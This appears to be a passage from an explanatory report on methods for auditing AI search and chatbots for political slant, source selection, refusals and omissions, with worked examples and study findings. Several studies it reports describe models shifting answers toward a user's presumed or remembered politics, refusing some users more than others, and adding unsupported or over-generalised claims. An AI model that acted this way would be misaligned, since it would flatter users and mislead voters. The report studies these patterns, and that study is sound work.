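Auditors can use a scripted browser to collect what the product displays. Xu and colleagues wrote a program that opened Google in a fresh browser, typed each search letter by letter with irregular pauses, clicked "Show more" and saved the AI Overview with its links. This takes more work than calling a developer interface. Google often changes the code of its results page, so the program located each overview by its icon and label. All the searches came from one place in Virginia, so the results may not represent what people elsewhere see. Wang and colleagues asked only 150 questions in three hours to avoid overloading the services. They warn that companies' terms may forbid automated browsing even for research. Auditors can instead copy answers by hand, as research assistants did for Kirgis and colleagues, but *Challenges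 of Auditing* (2026), a study of health questions, notes that manual copying is hard to scale when models change so often.

A fresh browser also has no history, but many real users have a long one. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Zannettou, 2026) analysed 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users and found that the system had created 96 per cent of them without being asked, and that 52 per cent contained psychological insights about the user. Auditors can invent users. *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, 2025) did this by giving ChatGPT political personas through its memory and custom instructions. But an invented user has only the traits that the researcher thought of, and usually states them more plainly than real people do. Researchers need access to real users' accounts to see the answers those users get.

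### The Princeton field audit

Researchers at Princeton University gained that access just before the 2026 midterm elections. For the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), they recruited 160 US ChatGPT users between 31 October and 3 November in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races. Participants first answered questions about their party, ideology and voting intention, and the researchers did not pass these answers on to ChatGPT. Participants then installed a browser extension that sent political questions through their own accounts and recorded the replies.

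Political scientists chose the questions, which covered the candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and voting advice. One was "How have the tariffs affected the country?" The extension sent each question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side). They received the four answers together in random order, with no indication of which ones were generated with memory on.

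The auditor asks each question four times, rather than once with memory and once without, because ChatGPT's answers vary even when the setting stays the same. Suppose memory had no effect and every answer to a question was equally likely to score 0 or −1. Any two answers would differ half the time, so the average gap between them would be half a point. An auditor with only one answer from each setting would mistake that gap for an effect of memory. Comparing two answers with memory off would also give an average gap of half a point, and subtracting one average gap from the other would leave zero.

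By that subtraction, answers with and without memory differed by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers without memory did, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale (p < 0.001). This figure doesn't show which way the answers moved, and more erratic answers with memory on could also have raised it. The researchers therefore also measured the direction. With memory on, answers shifted an average of 0.10 standard deviations towards the participant's own party (p < 0.05). Repeats matter less for this second result because chance differences in both directions tend to cancel out in an average, but they still make the estimate more precise.

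A shift of 0.10 standard deviations is half of what researchers conventionally call a small effect, but individual answers can move much further. With memory off, a Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer that scored 0. With memory on, the answer scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. The researchers chose that case as an illustration, though, and we can't tell from one pair of answers whether memory or chance caused the difference. Only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice made an outright recommendation, both with memory on.

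The researchers found no substantial differences in sources or tone, and concluded that the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasised. This is emphasis framing, and a reader who sees only one answer cannot notice it. Tameez (2026), in *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* for Nieman Lab, quotes the project's finding that answers with memory were 3 per cent shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

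The Algorithms+Elections Project calls the analysis preliminary and says the numbers may change. People who agree to install a research extension may differ from other users, and participants could hide parts of an answer before sharing it. The comparison may understate personalisation, because even with memory off a model can often access the user's name and approximate location. It also measures only the change that memory makes, so it would not detect a lean that ChatGPT's answers had both with and without memory.

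### When the auditor affects the answer

Even with memory turned off, the question itself can contain clues about who is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel tested this by asking six models the same political questions while changing only one sentence about the asker. They collected 30,990 responses through a developer interface. For 500 opinion-poll questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most, they compared each model's answer with those of each party's supporters in Pew Research Center surveys.

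With no introduction, the models were closer to Democrats on 70 to 77 per cent of the questions. When the question began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", the share fell to between 14 and 43 per cent, depending on the model. The same introduction from a progressive Democrat raised it only to between 85 and 93 per cent. On the study's main measure, the distance between a model's answers and those of each party's supporters, the rightward shift was about eight times as large as the leftward one. This is partly because the models were already closer to Democrats on about three-quarters of the questions and had little room to move further left.

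Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the models adapted their answers to a presumed asker even when given no introduction. When they asked the models to describe that person, 94 per cent of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic, often because of the multiple-choice format. On 30 of the most partisan questions, they asked which option the person wanted to hear. The models chose the Democratic option 75 per cent of the time with no introduction, 87 per cent for the progressive asker and 19 per cent for the conservative one. The researchers acknowledge that a model's account of its own answers may not reflect what produced them.

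The conservative sentence might also have worked as an instruction to answer like a conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel argue against this, noting that the models furthest to the left at the start moved furthest to the right, whereas a model with firm views should have resisted. That evidence is weak because there were only six models, and those that began further left had more room to move right whatever the cause. Their stronger argument is that the models already picked the Democratic option as the expected one when no instruction was present.

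The Princeton results suggest that real accounts have a much smaller effect than a declared identity. The two studies used different scales, and one-letter answers to poll questions may shift more easily than several paragraphs about a Senate race, so the effect sizes are not directly comparable. Still, an audit would probably exaggerate how much answers differ between ordinary users if every asker announced a party, and it would miss the difference if it used a single anonymous prompt.

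No asker is obviously neutral enough to be the standard. Törnberg and Schimmel tried introducing the asker as a student doing civics homework, a retiree with a postal survey and an "ordinary American". The answers given to the student matched those given with no introduction, while the other two got answers slightly further to the right. They recommend that auditors vary the asker and report how far the answers move, along with the score from the default prompt.

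## Measuring which issues and sources a summary puts forward

After collecting an engine's answers, an auditor can work out its agenda mostly by counting, as McCombs and Shaw did in Chapel Hill. The auditor measures how much space each issue gets, ranks the issues and compares the ranking with a baseline.

### Shares, ranks and displaced attention

A hypothetical auditor asks an engine many times, in several wordings, what the big issues in an election are, and sorts the text of the answers by issue. For a baseline, the auditor sorts a month of newspaper coverage the same way.

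| Issue (invented figures) | Engine, % of text | Press, % of text |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | 40 | 30 |
| Immigration | 25 | 15 |
| Health | 15 | 25 |
| Abortion | 12 | 18 |
| Climate | 8 | 12 |

Both rankings start with the economy and end with climate. Immigration comes second in the engine's answers and fourth in the press, so health and abortion each rank one place lower in the answers than in the press. Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree, from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. The differences in rank are 0, 2, 1, 1 and 0, and their squares add up to 6. For n issues, the correlation is 1 − 6 × (sum of squares) ÷ (n(n² − 1)). With five issues, that is 1 − 36/120, or 0.7.

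The auditor can also use the percentages to measure how much attention the engine has displaced. The gaps between the columns are 10, 10, 10, 6 and 4 points, which add up to 40. That total counts each displaced point twice, once for the issue that gains it and once for the issue that loses it, so the auditor halves it. The engine would have to move 20 per cent of its text to other issues to match the press.

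The rank correlation ignores the size of the gaps between the issues' shares. An engine that gave the same five issues 60, 30, 5, 3 and 2 per cent would still score 0.7, although it had displaced 45 percentage points. With only five issues, a score this high can also arise by chance, because 14 of the 120 possible orders match the press at least this well. The score also depends on how the auditor defines the issues. If the auditor files abortion under health, the correlation rises to 0.8 and health overtakes the economy as the main issue in the press, though the texts are the same.

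Counting the answers that mention an issue can give a different result from counting the words about it. Climate might appear in 95 answers out of 100 but take up only 8 per cent of the text, because each of those answers mentions it in a closing clause. The first count measures how often readers see the issue at all, and the second how much they read about it. The auditor can also record which issue comes first, since some readers will stop reading after it.

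The same methods work on the arguments within an issue. In *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026) asked eight models 28 debate questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment. A professional debater had written up to seven key points for each side. The models answered every question five times at each of six length settings, from 50 words to no limit. An AI judge then recorded which key points each answer asserted, which it raised only to dismiss, and how many words it spent on each point.

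Shortening the answers shows which points a model drops first. Only 13 to 22 per cent of the key points, depending on the model, appeared in at least half of the answers at every length from 50 to 200 words. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan treat this share as a measure of how consistent a model is between runs, so a low share does not mean that the model selects carefully. Even with a 1,000-word limit, no model asserted more than 58.4 per cent of the points on average.

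All eight models gave more prominence to libertarian points than to authoritarian ones on social questions, and to left-wing points than to right-wing ones on economic questions. This held for which points they included, which they kept in short answers and how many words they gave each side, except that Grok 4's choice of economic points leaned left slightly less than the list of points itself did. Answers opened with a libertarian argument 62.5 per cent of the time and with a left-wing one 57.3 per cent of the time. Only nine of the 28 topics had an economic side, so the economic result is less certain. The study measures emphasis without assessing whether the emphasised arguments are sound, and using a list with equal numbers of points for each side assumes that both sides deserve equal space.

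### What AI models looked up before the 2026 Senate elections

An AI engine's web searches show some of its priorities before it writes an answer. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) recorded these searches during the US midterm campaign for *Inside AI's election news diet*, an article in the newsletter Free Systems. Every day from 17 October to 3 November, they asked five AI models, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the same simple question about each of the 35 Senate races. They collected more than 15,750 answers, or about five a day from each model on each race. The question was open-ended, so each model had to select what to give a voter, such as polling figures, the candidates' positions or instructions on how to vote.

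Claude searched for polls in 30 per cent of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6 per cent. GPT and Gemini rarely searched for polls and searched mainly for the candidates' positions. Grok searched for the candidates, the issues and how to vote.

Critics of election journalism have long drawn a similar contrast between horse-race coverage, which is about who is ahead, and issue coverage, which is about what the candidates would do. A Santa Clara University article on prediction markets in the news defines horse-race stories as "the routine reduction of election coverage to poll standings" and notes that they remain a staple despite ethicists' criticism. In agenda-setting terms, both cover the same subject, the election, but stress different attributes of it. A voter who learns mostly about polls may come to see a candidate chiefly as a likely winner or loser.

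Prediction markets add to horse-race coverage. According to the Santa Clara article, many news organisations now have arrangements with Kalshi or Polymarket, where people bet on future events, and some show the betting odds on the same screens as polls. Miyazaki and Thompson found that some models cited Kalshi more often than any site that averages polls.

The searches are weaker evidence of what voters read. A model may have learned a senator's record in training but can only get last week's poll from the web, so it could search mostly for polls and still write mostly about policy. News articles that Claude found while looking for polls may also have described the candidates' positions. A voter who asks about tariffs will prompt different searches from one who asks an open question about the race.

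The models also cited different sources. Government websites, mostly those of state election offices, made up about a quarter of GPT's citations, and the candidates' own sites almost a fifth. More than half of Claude's citations were to news, and it also cited Wikipedia and polls but almost never government or campaign sites. The news outlet that GPT cited most was AP, while Claude cited Yahoo most, Gemini PBS and Grok the New York Times. When two models answered the same question on the same day, most pairs had less than 10 per cent of their sources in common.

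### How much overlap to expect

Researchers usually measure the overlap between two lists of sources with the Jaccard index, the number of sources on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of nine pages with three in common contain 15 different pages, so they score 3/15, or 0.2. An overlap score means little unless we also know how much an engine's sources overlap when it answers the same question twice.

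*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* measured both kinds of overlap, between systems and between repeated runs of the same system. In December 2025, the study ran 11,500 searches through Google's ordinary results, AI Overviews and the Gemini chatbot's developer interface. On the 7,439 searches for which all three gave sources, the average overlap score was 0.18 between AI Overviews and the ordinary results, 0.16 between Gemini and the ordinary results, and 0.11 between AI Overviews and Gemini, although Google makes all three. The study also ran 100 of the searches twice on each system, and the two runs scored 0.78 for ordinary results, 0.66 for AI Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini. The systems therefore differ from each other much more than each one varies between runs, though a score of 0.46 means that two identical Gemini searches shared only about six sources out of ten.

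*Ask Again* (2026) measured how much lists in AI answers change between repeats, which gives a rough comparison for the Senate figure. It compared the sites, rather than the exact pages, behind repeated answers. The average score was 0.85 for Perplexity, 0.54 for ChatGPT and 0.38 for Gemini. So chance variation alone would keep two models well short of complete agreement, but it is unlikely to explain an overlap below a tenth.

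Measured overlap can depend heavily on whether a study compares sites across all questions or exact pages for each question. In *Answer Bubbles*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) put 11,000 real search questions to several systems and compared the 100 sites that each cited most overall. The overlap between AI Overviews and Google's ordinary results was 0.68, while the search version of GPT-4o mini had an overlap of only about 0.25 with either Google system. The earlier study, which compared exact pages question by question, found an overlap of 0.18 between AI Overviews and ordinary results. The two studies can both be right, since two systems can rely on the same popular sites overall and still choose different pages for a particular question.

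AI search tools can draw on different sources and still give similar answers. Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) ran 500 searches in English and Chinese for *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*. Baidu's and Google's Chinese answers drew on almost entirely different sites, with an overlap score of 0.032. The answers were still fairly close in meaning, with a median similarity between 0.70 and 0.81 across the pairs of settings, where 1 is the maximum. But the similarity score compares general content, so two answers about the same ballot measure could score high and still recommend opposite votes. It also covers only about the first hundred words of each answer.

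*Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* offers better evidence on content. The researchers used a language model to list the concepts that appeared in any system's response to a question, then checked how many each system covered. Google's ten ordinary results together covered 78 per cent of the concepts, and AI Overviews covered 74 per cent. A version of GPT-4o that chose when to search covered 71 per cent, although it cited only 0.4 pages per question on average. The totals were similar, but the systems often covered different concepts. This method can't detect a concept that every system left out, because the list comes from the systems' output.

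Chatbots can differ substantially on voting questions. Voting Monitor's *2026 Senate Toss-Ups*, which follows eight statewide races and one for a seat in Alaska's state senate, asks ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok every day which candidate best fits a voter's stated priority. In the 30 days to 1 November, at least one chatbot named a different candidate from the others on 42 per cent of identical questions. The project does not show that different sources caused this, and the multiple-choice format may make a chatbot pick one candidate when it would normally describe several.

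### Concentration on a few outlets

Engines that share few sources can still each depend on a handful of outlets. The usual measure of this concentration is the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is the average difference in citations between all pairs of outlets, divided by twice the average number of citations per outlet. The result is 0 if every outlet has the same number of citations and approaches 1 if one outlet has nearly all of them.

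The coefficient can be misleading because it covers only the outlets that the engine cited at least once. An engine that cited two newspapers seven times each, and nothing else, would score 0. If it also cited four local papers once each, its score would rise to 0.44, although its readers would see more outlets. It is best to also report the number of outlets and the largest outlets' share of citations.

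In Li and colleagues' audit, Baidu's Chinese answers scored 0.895, compared with 0.50 for Google's Chinese answers. One site accounted for 27.1 per cent of Baidu's source listings, and Baidu's most frequent sources included its own encyclopedia, publishing platform and question-and-answer service. Google also favours its own sites, though less strongly. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, the share of searches with YouTube among the sources was 17 percentage points higher for AI Overviews than for ordinary results.

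The same study included questions about what each member of Congress, and each runner-up in the last election, was known for. The share of these questions for which Congress's website, congress.gov, appeared was 47 percentage points lower in AI Overviews than in ordinary results, and 52 points lower in Gemini. AI Overviews made more use of news sites such as the New York Times and Politico, while Gemini made more use of Ballotpedia and Grokipedia. News accounts may explain a politician's record better than a list of bills does, but journalists have already chosen which parts to stress.

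In *Synthetic Sources?*, ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity cited 26,266 different pages in answer to 712 questions on politics, health and the environment. Twenty-five sites received 23.8 per cent of all citations, while 59 per cent of the sites received just one. Citations were most concentrated in ChatGPT, with a Gini coefficient of 0.65, and least concentrated in Copilot, with 0.49.

A wider spread of sources did not mean better ones. Pangram, a program that detects AI-generated writing, flagged about 16 per cent of the 19,154 pages the researchers could retrieve. The share was 27.8 per cent for Copilot, 14.7 for Gemini, 9.4 for Perplexity and 7.3 for ChatGPT. About 97 per cent of the flagged pages came from outside the 25 most-cited sites. If AI-written pages partly repeat other pages, ten citations may represent fewer than ten independent accounts, so counting citations may overstate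 the variety of sources.

The true share may be higher than 16 per cent. Pangram made no errors on 400 test texts, but it missed 31 per cent of 105 articles from sites that journalists had reported as publishing AI-generated content. Some of those articles may have had human authors, so the real miss rate is uncertain. The flagged pages, some of which were on government sites, were also not necessarily wrong, because neither the detector nor the count assessed accuracy.

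### What a citation count cannot show

Citations are easy to count, so audits can be very large. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes one for the 2026 midterms that covered 151,872 answers and 1,571,181 citations, or about ten per answer. But a citation shows only that a link appeared with the text. In the speed-limit example, the engine might cite the taxi firm's page only for the date of the vote, or it might take the whole argument from that page. Either way, the count would include one source opposed to the measure.

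Huang and colleagues tried to measure how much each cited page contributed. They split 1,100 answers from each system into single factual statements, divided the cited pages into passages of about 100 words, and used a language model to estimate whether each passage supported each statement. In AI Overviews, pages from social media and forums supported the text 22 percentage points less than the average page cited in the same answer. Wikipedia pages supported it 5 points more, and pages shorter than 200 words 18 points less. Readers who see several Reddit threads in a source list may therefore think ordinary users shaped an answer when they had little influence. Huang and colleagues did not check this automatic scoring against human judgments, and short pages may score low because they contain less text to match.

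Changing the sources also changes the answer only slightly. *Ask Again* compared pairs of ChatGPT answers that came from the same search. On a measure that gives more weight to the top of the list, their lists matched at 0.82 when they cited the same sites and 0.77 when they cited different ones. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* reports a much closer link, with a correlation of 0.62 between the similarity of two AI Overviews' sources and the similarity of their wording. But that figure pools different questions, and a question with one obvious answer will tend to have both stable sources and stable wording. *Ask Again* removed this effect by comparing repeats of the same question, and found correlations of about 0.1 or lower.

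The list of cited sources may also be incomplete. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (2026), a study of how brands become visible in AI search, cites work by Strauss and colleagues that distinguishes the pages a system appears to have visited from those it cites. A page can therefore influence an answer without being counted. Counting by site name can also misclassify a source, for instance when a partisan site poses as a local newspaper.

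Huang and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center study in which people clicked on a source inside an AI summary in only 1 per cent of visits. Source counts are still good evidence of which publishers get credit, but because few readers open the links, an auditor has to measure the summary's text to find out which issues and arguments reached them.

### Refusals and missing answers

An engine can also take an issue off its agenda by refusing to discuss it, and an auditor who handles refusals badly may not notice. Suppose the engine in the invented election now refuses every question about abortion and leaves the subject out of its lists, while the other four issues keep their proportions. The auditor should count abortion as 0 per cent, which lowers the correlation with the press from 0.7 to 0.5 and raises the displaced attention from 20 points to 29. If the auditor instead treats abortion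 as missing data and compares only the other four issues, the correlation rises to 0.8 and the displaced attention falls to 19 points, so the engine appears to match the press better because it stopped discussing an issue.

Auditors face the same choice in practice. In Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's study, Gemma 4 31B refused every question about prostitution, and both Gemma and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused most questions about choosing a baby's sex. The researchers dropped the 75 missing answers. This hardly affects averages over the other 6,645 answers, but it leaves those two topics less well covered.

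Scoring a refusal as a neutral answer can hide a lean. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that all the systems except GPT looked balanced when refusals got the middle score. With refusals excluded, DeepSeek's few answers were liberal for everyone except strong conservatives. GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral refused conservative users significantly more often than liberal ones, Claude refused liberal users more often, and Grok treated both alike.

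Refusals can depend on the topic as well as the user. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) gave models biographies of imaginary users. Two of Meta's Llama models often refused questions about Gaza, Indigenous rights, abortion and Ukraine but rarely refused those about climate, healthcare and gun control. Both also refused conservative users more often than liberal ones, and the smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, refused them 1.6 times as often. Its refusal rate varied by 17 percentage points with the user's race and by 13 with ideology. It refused 29.7 per cent of these requests overall, far more than newer models such as GPT-6 Luna, at 2.4 per cent, so its pattern may not be typical of the products that most people use now.

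A high refusal rate alone is not a sign of bias. *Poli-Bias* (2026) put paired questions about international conflicts to several models. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-122B refused at similar rates, 21.1 and 22.2 per cent of responses. But GPT-OSS-120B refused only one question of the pair in 3.8 per cent of cases, compared with 18.0 per cent for Qwen3.5-122B. When GPT-OSS-120B refused, it usually refused both questions, while Qwen3.5-122B often answered one and refused the other.

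Refusals can also determine which models a study covers. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) asked models to predict how favourably Americans viewed the 2024 presidential candidates, and some declined. The paper suggests that deliberate safeguards against misleading election forecasts may have caused the refusals. The analysis could include only the models that gave usable figures, and the paper warns that these may be the ones most willing to make confident predictions.

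These patterns change with company policy, so an audit from one election may not hold for the next. In September, *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, TIME, 2026) reported that Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude were starting to answer more questions about the midterms. It also described a study that found nearly a third of their answers about voting incomplete or outdated. When chatbots refuse fewer questions, voters see more issues, but they may also be misled more often.

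A missing AI Overview has a milder effect, because Google still shows its ordinary results. Whether an overview appears is also hard to predict from the topic alone. *How Generative AI Disrupts Search* found AI Overviews for 93.8 per cent of its questions about politicians. In the audit of 55,393 trending searches, most of which were not full questions, politically sensitive topics produced fewer overviews than other topics.

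Partial refusals are the hardest to count. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), a study of how models describe political figures in several languages, includes a category for replies that give some background but no useful answer. A search for stock phrases such as "I can't help with that" would miss many of these, so the researchers used a language model to find them. They also looked for descriptions that read like complete answers but left facts out, which a count of refusals would miss.

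## Measuring what a summary leaves out or changes

An auditor cannot learn which arguments reached readers by counting citations, so the next step is to compare the summary with its sources. The usual unit of comparison is the atomic claim, a single checkable statement. "The spray works within three weeks and costs about $20" contains two claims, because either half could be true without the other.

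### Matching claims

The auditor collects the pages that the engine cited, splits them into atomic claims and merges duplicates, so that a fact on three pages counts once. The auditor then labels each claim by kind, such as harm or benefit, or by the party it favours. Labelling is best done before reading the summary, because an auditor who already suspects a slant may label ambiguous claims to fit. Finally, the auditor checks which claims appear in the summary and calculates the share included for each label.

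In an invented example, someone asks an answer engine whether to use a selective herbicide on a weedy lawn. The pages the engine cites contain ten relevant claims.

| Claim in the sources (invented) | Kind | In the summary? |
|---|---|---|
| The spray can drift onto flower beds | Harm | Yes |
| It kills clover, which bees feed on | Harm | Yes |
| It can damage newly sown grass | Harm | Yes |
| Pets must stay off the lawn until it dries | Harm | Yes |
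| It can irritate the skin | Harm | No |
| Rain can wash it into streams | Harm | No |
| It kills most broad-leaved weeds | Benefit | Yes |
| It leaves established grass unharmed | Benefit | No |
| It works within three weeks | Benefit | No |
| It takes much less time than digging | Benefit | No |

The summary contains four of the six harms (67 per cent) and one of the four benefits (25 per cent). Every statement in it is true, so it would pass a fact-check. But the reader would not learn that the spray leaves established grass unharmed, which is the main reason to buy a selective herbicide.

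This one summary is no evidence that the engine leans against herbicides. There are 252 ways to choose five claims out of ten, and 66 of them include at least four of the six harms, so an engine that picked claims at random would do this about 26 per cent of the time. There may also be a good reason for the selection, for instance if the user had mentioned a dog.

A hundred such summaries would be much better evidence. Suppose each covers a different product and includes five claims chosen from six harms and four benefits. If the claims were chosen at random, the summaries would include three harms each on average, and the average across all hundred would nearly always fall between 2.8 and 3.2. An average of 3.5 would rule out chance, even though a typical summary would have only half a harm more than expected, too little for any reader to notice.

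Even then, the auditor would know only that the engine favours mentioning harms over benefits. Warnings may deserve the extra space, since a reader who misses one could get hurt. Comparing topics helps separate caution from slant. An engine that includes more harms than benefits on every subject is probably just cautious. If it does this for nuclear power but the reverse for wind farms, caution can't explain the difference, though differing evidence might.

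Matching also requires judgment. If a source includes a warning that the spray can damage newly sown grass, most people would accept "can be hard on young lawns" in the summary as a match. "Can harm your lawn" drops the limit to new grass, but a lenient matcher would still count the claim as included. Auditors therefore need a separate label for claims that a summary includes but changes.

Researchers can also start from the summary and check whether the sources support each claim in it. This catches inventions and distortions but misses omissions, so the herbicide summary would score 100 per cent. It also takes much less work, because a summary may contain a dozen claims and its sources several hundred, which is probably why large audits tend to use this method.

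### Claims that Google's AI Overviews add

Xu and colleagues checked support in this way for the 7,583 AI Overviews that their trending searches produced. Just over half of the searches were about sport. Politics contributed only 162 overviews, because 7.5 per cent of political searches produced one. The rate for health was 26.6 per cent, so Google doesn't withhold overviews on every sensitive subject.

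The rate for political searches may not be typical. The ADM+S Centre reports that nearly half of the political and news-related searches in an Australian study produced an overview. The two studies used different searches, and overviews in Xu and colleagues' sample were almost seven times as common for questions as for other searches. The gap may therefore reflect how the searches were worded more than any difference in Google's policy.

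Nearly 30 per cent of the sites that the overviews cited did not appear on the first page of results for the same search, so readers who scroll down will often find different publishers from those behind the summary. On a scale from 0 to 1 built from expert and crowd ratings of news sites, cited pages from outside the first page averaged 0.757 and the other cited pages 0.724. Cited pages as a whole scored higher than the first-page results (0.732 against 0.611), partly because only 14 per cent of them came from social media, forums and video sites, compared with half of the first-page links. But the top three links on the page scored slightly higher than the overviews' sources, so a searcher who read only those would not have got better sources from the overviews. At least half of the cited pages carried display advertising, which earns nothing when a reader stops at the summary.

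Xu and colleagues used Grok 4.1 Fast, a language model from xAI, to split each overview into atomic claims, about 13 on average, and compare each claim with the full text of every cited page the researchers could collect. Of 98,020 claims, 84.6 per cent had clear support and 4.4 per cent had support only in broader terms. The other 11.0 per cent fell into three groups. A cited page contradicted 2.7 per cent of all claims. For example, one overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, while its sources described a flyby. The sources disagreed with each other on 1.4 per cent, and the largest group, 7.0 per cent, was labelled "omitted".

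The paper calls omission the dominant failure, but it counts a claim as "omitted" when the claim appears in the overview and in none of the cited pages, which is nearly the reverse of the usual meaning. For example, one overview listed AXS as a seller of tickets for the Coachella festival when no cited page mentioned AXS. Xu and colleagues' study is strong evidence that overviews add material, but it did not measure whether they leave out material that their sources contain, as the summary in the herbicide example did. An overview that dropped every argument for one side of a ballot measure could therefore count as perfectly faithful.

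An unsupported claim is also not necessarily false, and the 11.0 per cent is probably too high. The researchers did not collect pages from sites such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit. If those sites supported every unsupported claim in the overviews that cited them, the figure would fall to about 5.3 per cent. In weather searches, forecasts had changed by the time the program saved the cited pages. Only 48.2 per cent of claims had support in the climate category, which consisted largely of such searches. The figures for politics and health were 93.7 and 94.8 per cent, among the highest of any topic.

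Two people checked the method by hand. The model was right on 98 of the 100 verdicts they reviewed. It was less reliable at splitting overviews into claims. In another sample of 100 overviews, it extracted 1,379 claims but missed 273 facts. The test was also lenient, because it counted support from any cited page, even if the overview had attached the claim to a different page.

Oumi, an AI start-up, got a worse result when it tested the overviews on 1,609 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with known answers. About 91 per cent of the overviews contained the correct answer, but the cited sources supported only 67 per cent of the claims. TechSpot reports that Google called the test flawed because it did not reflect what people search for. The two studies' results are closer for whole overviews. In Xu and colleagues' sample, 41.9 per cent had support for every claim,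 while 39 per cent of Oumi's were both correct and fully supported. In both sets, most overviews contained at least one claim that the links did not support, though missing pages account for some of those cases.

### Incomplete answers about voting

Real omission is easiest to measure when somebody has published a complete list. For elections, state officials list the candidates, and each name works as an atomic claim. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested ChatGPT and Google's AI answers on common voter questions. In September and October 2025, 8.2 per cent of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9 per cent of Google's contained a factual error. The researchers found no errors in the 402 answers from a second round, which covered Arizona, Michigan and Pennsylvania in January and February 2026.

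Many of those accurate answers were incomplete. When asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out at least one declared candidate in 88.9 per cent of its answers, and Google did so in 44.4 per cent of its written summaries. For attorney general, the rates were 35.7 per cent for ChatGPT and 42.9 per cent for Google. Arizona was the hardest case. It had at least nine candidates for governor, with more still filing, and every written answer about that race was incomplete.

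These rates probably rest on few answers, since 88.9 per cent is 8 out of 9 or 16 out of 18. They also count an answer that misses one candidate the same as one that misses eight. To check for slant, an auditor would have to calculate the survival rate separately for each party, and for well-known and little-known candidates. If the missing names mostly belong to minor candidates, the omission strengthens the front-runners without favouring a party. Being left out may matter more to those minor candidates than any wording, because a voter can't consider someone whose name never appears.

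States United attributes the gaps to systems that check the web only periodically and so lag behind official filings. The choice of sources is at least part of the cause. ChatGPT's answers about the governors' races included an average of 5.6 links to Wikipedia, and almost no answers about candidates linked directly to a state election site, which would have had the current list. ChatGPT referred to such a site in 88.2 per cent of its answers about polling places, but in only 33.6 per cent of its other answers.

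Around 2 February, Google began replacing many of its written answers to election questions with lists of links without explanatory text. Before the change, 55.6 per cent of its written answers had mentioned a state election site. The average number of links rose from 3.7 to 9.6, so an auditor who looked only at citations would have recorded an improvement. The change also prevented the researchers from testing whether a history of election-sceptic browsing would alter a written summary, because all 79 answers collected through the account with that history were lists of links.

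### Journalists as judges of missing context

Most news stories have no official list of what a complete account must contain. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, relied on professional judgment instead. For its *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries tested how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered news questions in 14 languages. ASIS International's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust* reports that journalists rated more than 3,000 answers for accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, and whether they gave key context. The context criterion comes closest to measuring omission.

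According to *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report*, a trade-press article, 45 per cent of the AI-generated answers had at least one significant problem. Serious sourcing problems affected 31 per cent and major inaccuracies 20 per cent. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76 per cent of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing. The 45 per cent figure is weak evidence about omission because many answers had other kinds of problems.

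The BBC had run an earlier test alone. The EBU compared only the BBC's answers in each round and found that the share with significant problems had fallen from 51 to 37 per cent. All of these figures date from 2025 or earlier, and the assistants have changed a great deal since.

Human judges can notice a missing fact that no cited page contains, while claim matching cannot. But their ratings depend on what they consider essential, and two good editors may disagree about that. Public broadcasters also have an interest in the outcome. The EBU and its members used the results to press regulators to enforce laws on information integrity and media pluralism. The ratings still deserve consideration, but an audit of missing context would be more convincing if some judges had no stake in it.

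### Claims that survive in a changed form

A summary can cover the right subject but change the claim. In October 2025 the Norwegian News Agency published an AI-written summary of an annual security report by the telecoms company Telenor. Rettberg (2026) recounts in *LLMs are metaphor machines* that the summary named extreme weather as the top threat, while the report had named hybrid warfare. The agency withdrew the story after other journalists discovered invented citations. Rettberg argues that such substitutions are systematic, because language models choose words by association and write around a difficult theme without stating it. One summary can't establish that, but claim matching could test it by checking whether summaries of many security reports leave out military threats more often than natural ones.

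Over-generalisation is a less visible change. For example, a trial might find that a drug lowered blood pressure in 60 men over 65, and the summary might read "the drug lowers blood pressure". A loose matcher counts the claim as kept because the subject and the direction of the effect are right, but the claim now covers women and younger people, whom the trial didn't test. To catch this, an auditor has to record each claim's limits along with its content, including who took part, for how long, and how certain the researchers were.

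Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models produced broader conclusions than the originals, even when told to be accurate. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in 26 to 73 per cent of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by people, a useful baseline because people also drop qualifications when space is short. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones, though all ten are now well behind current systems.

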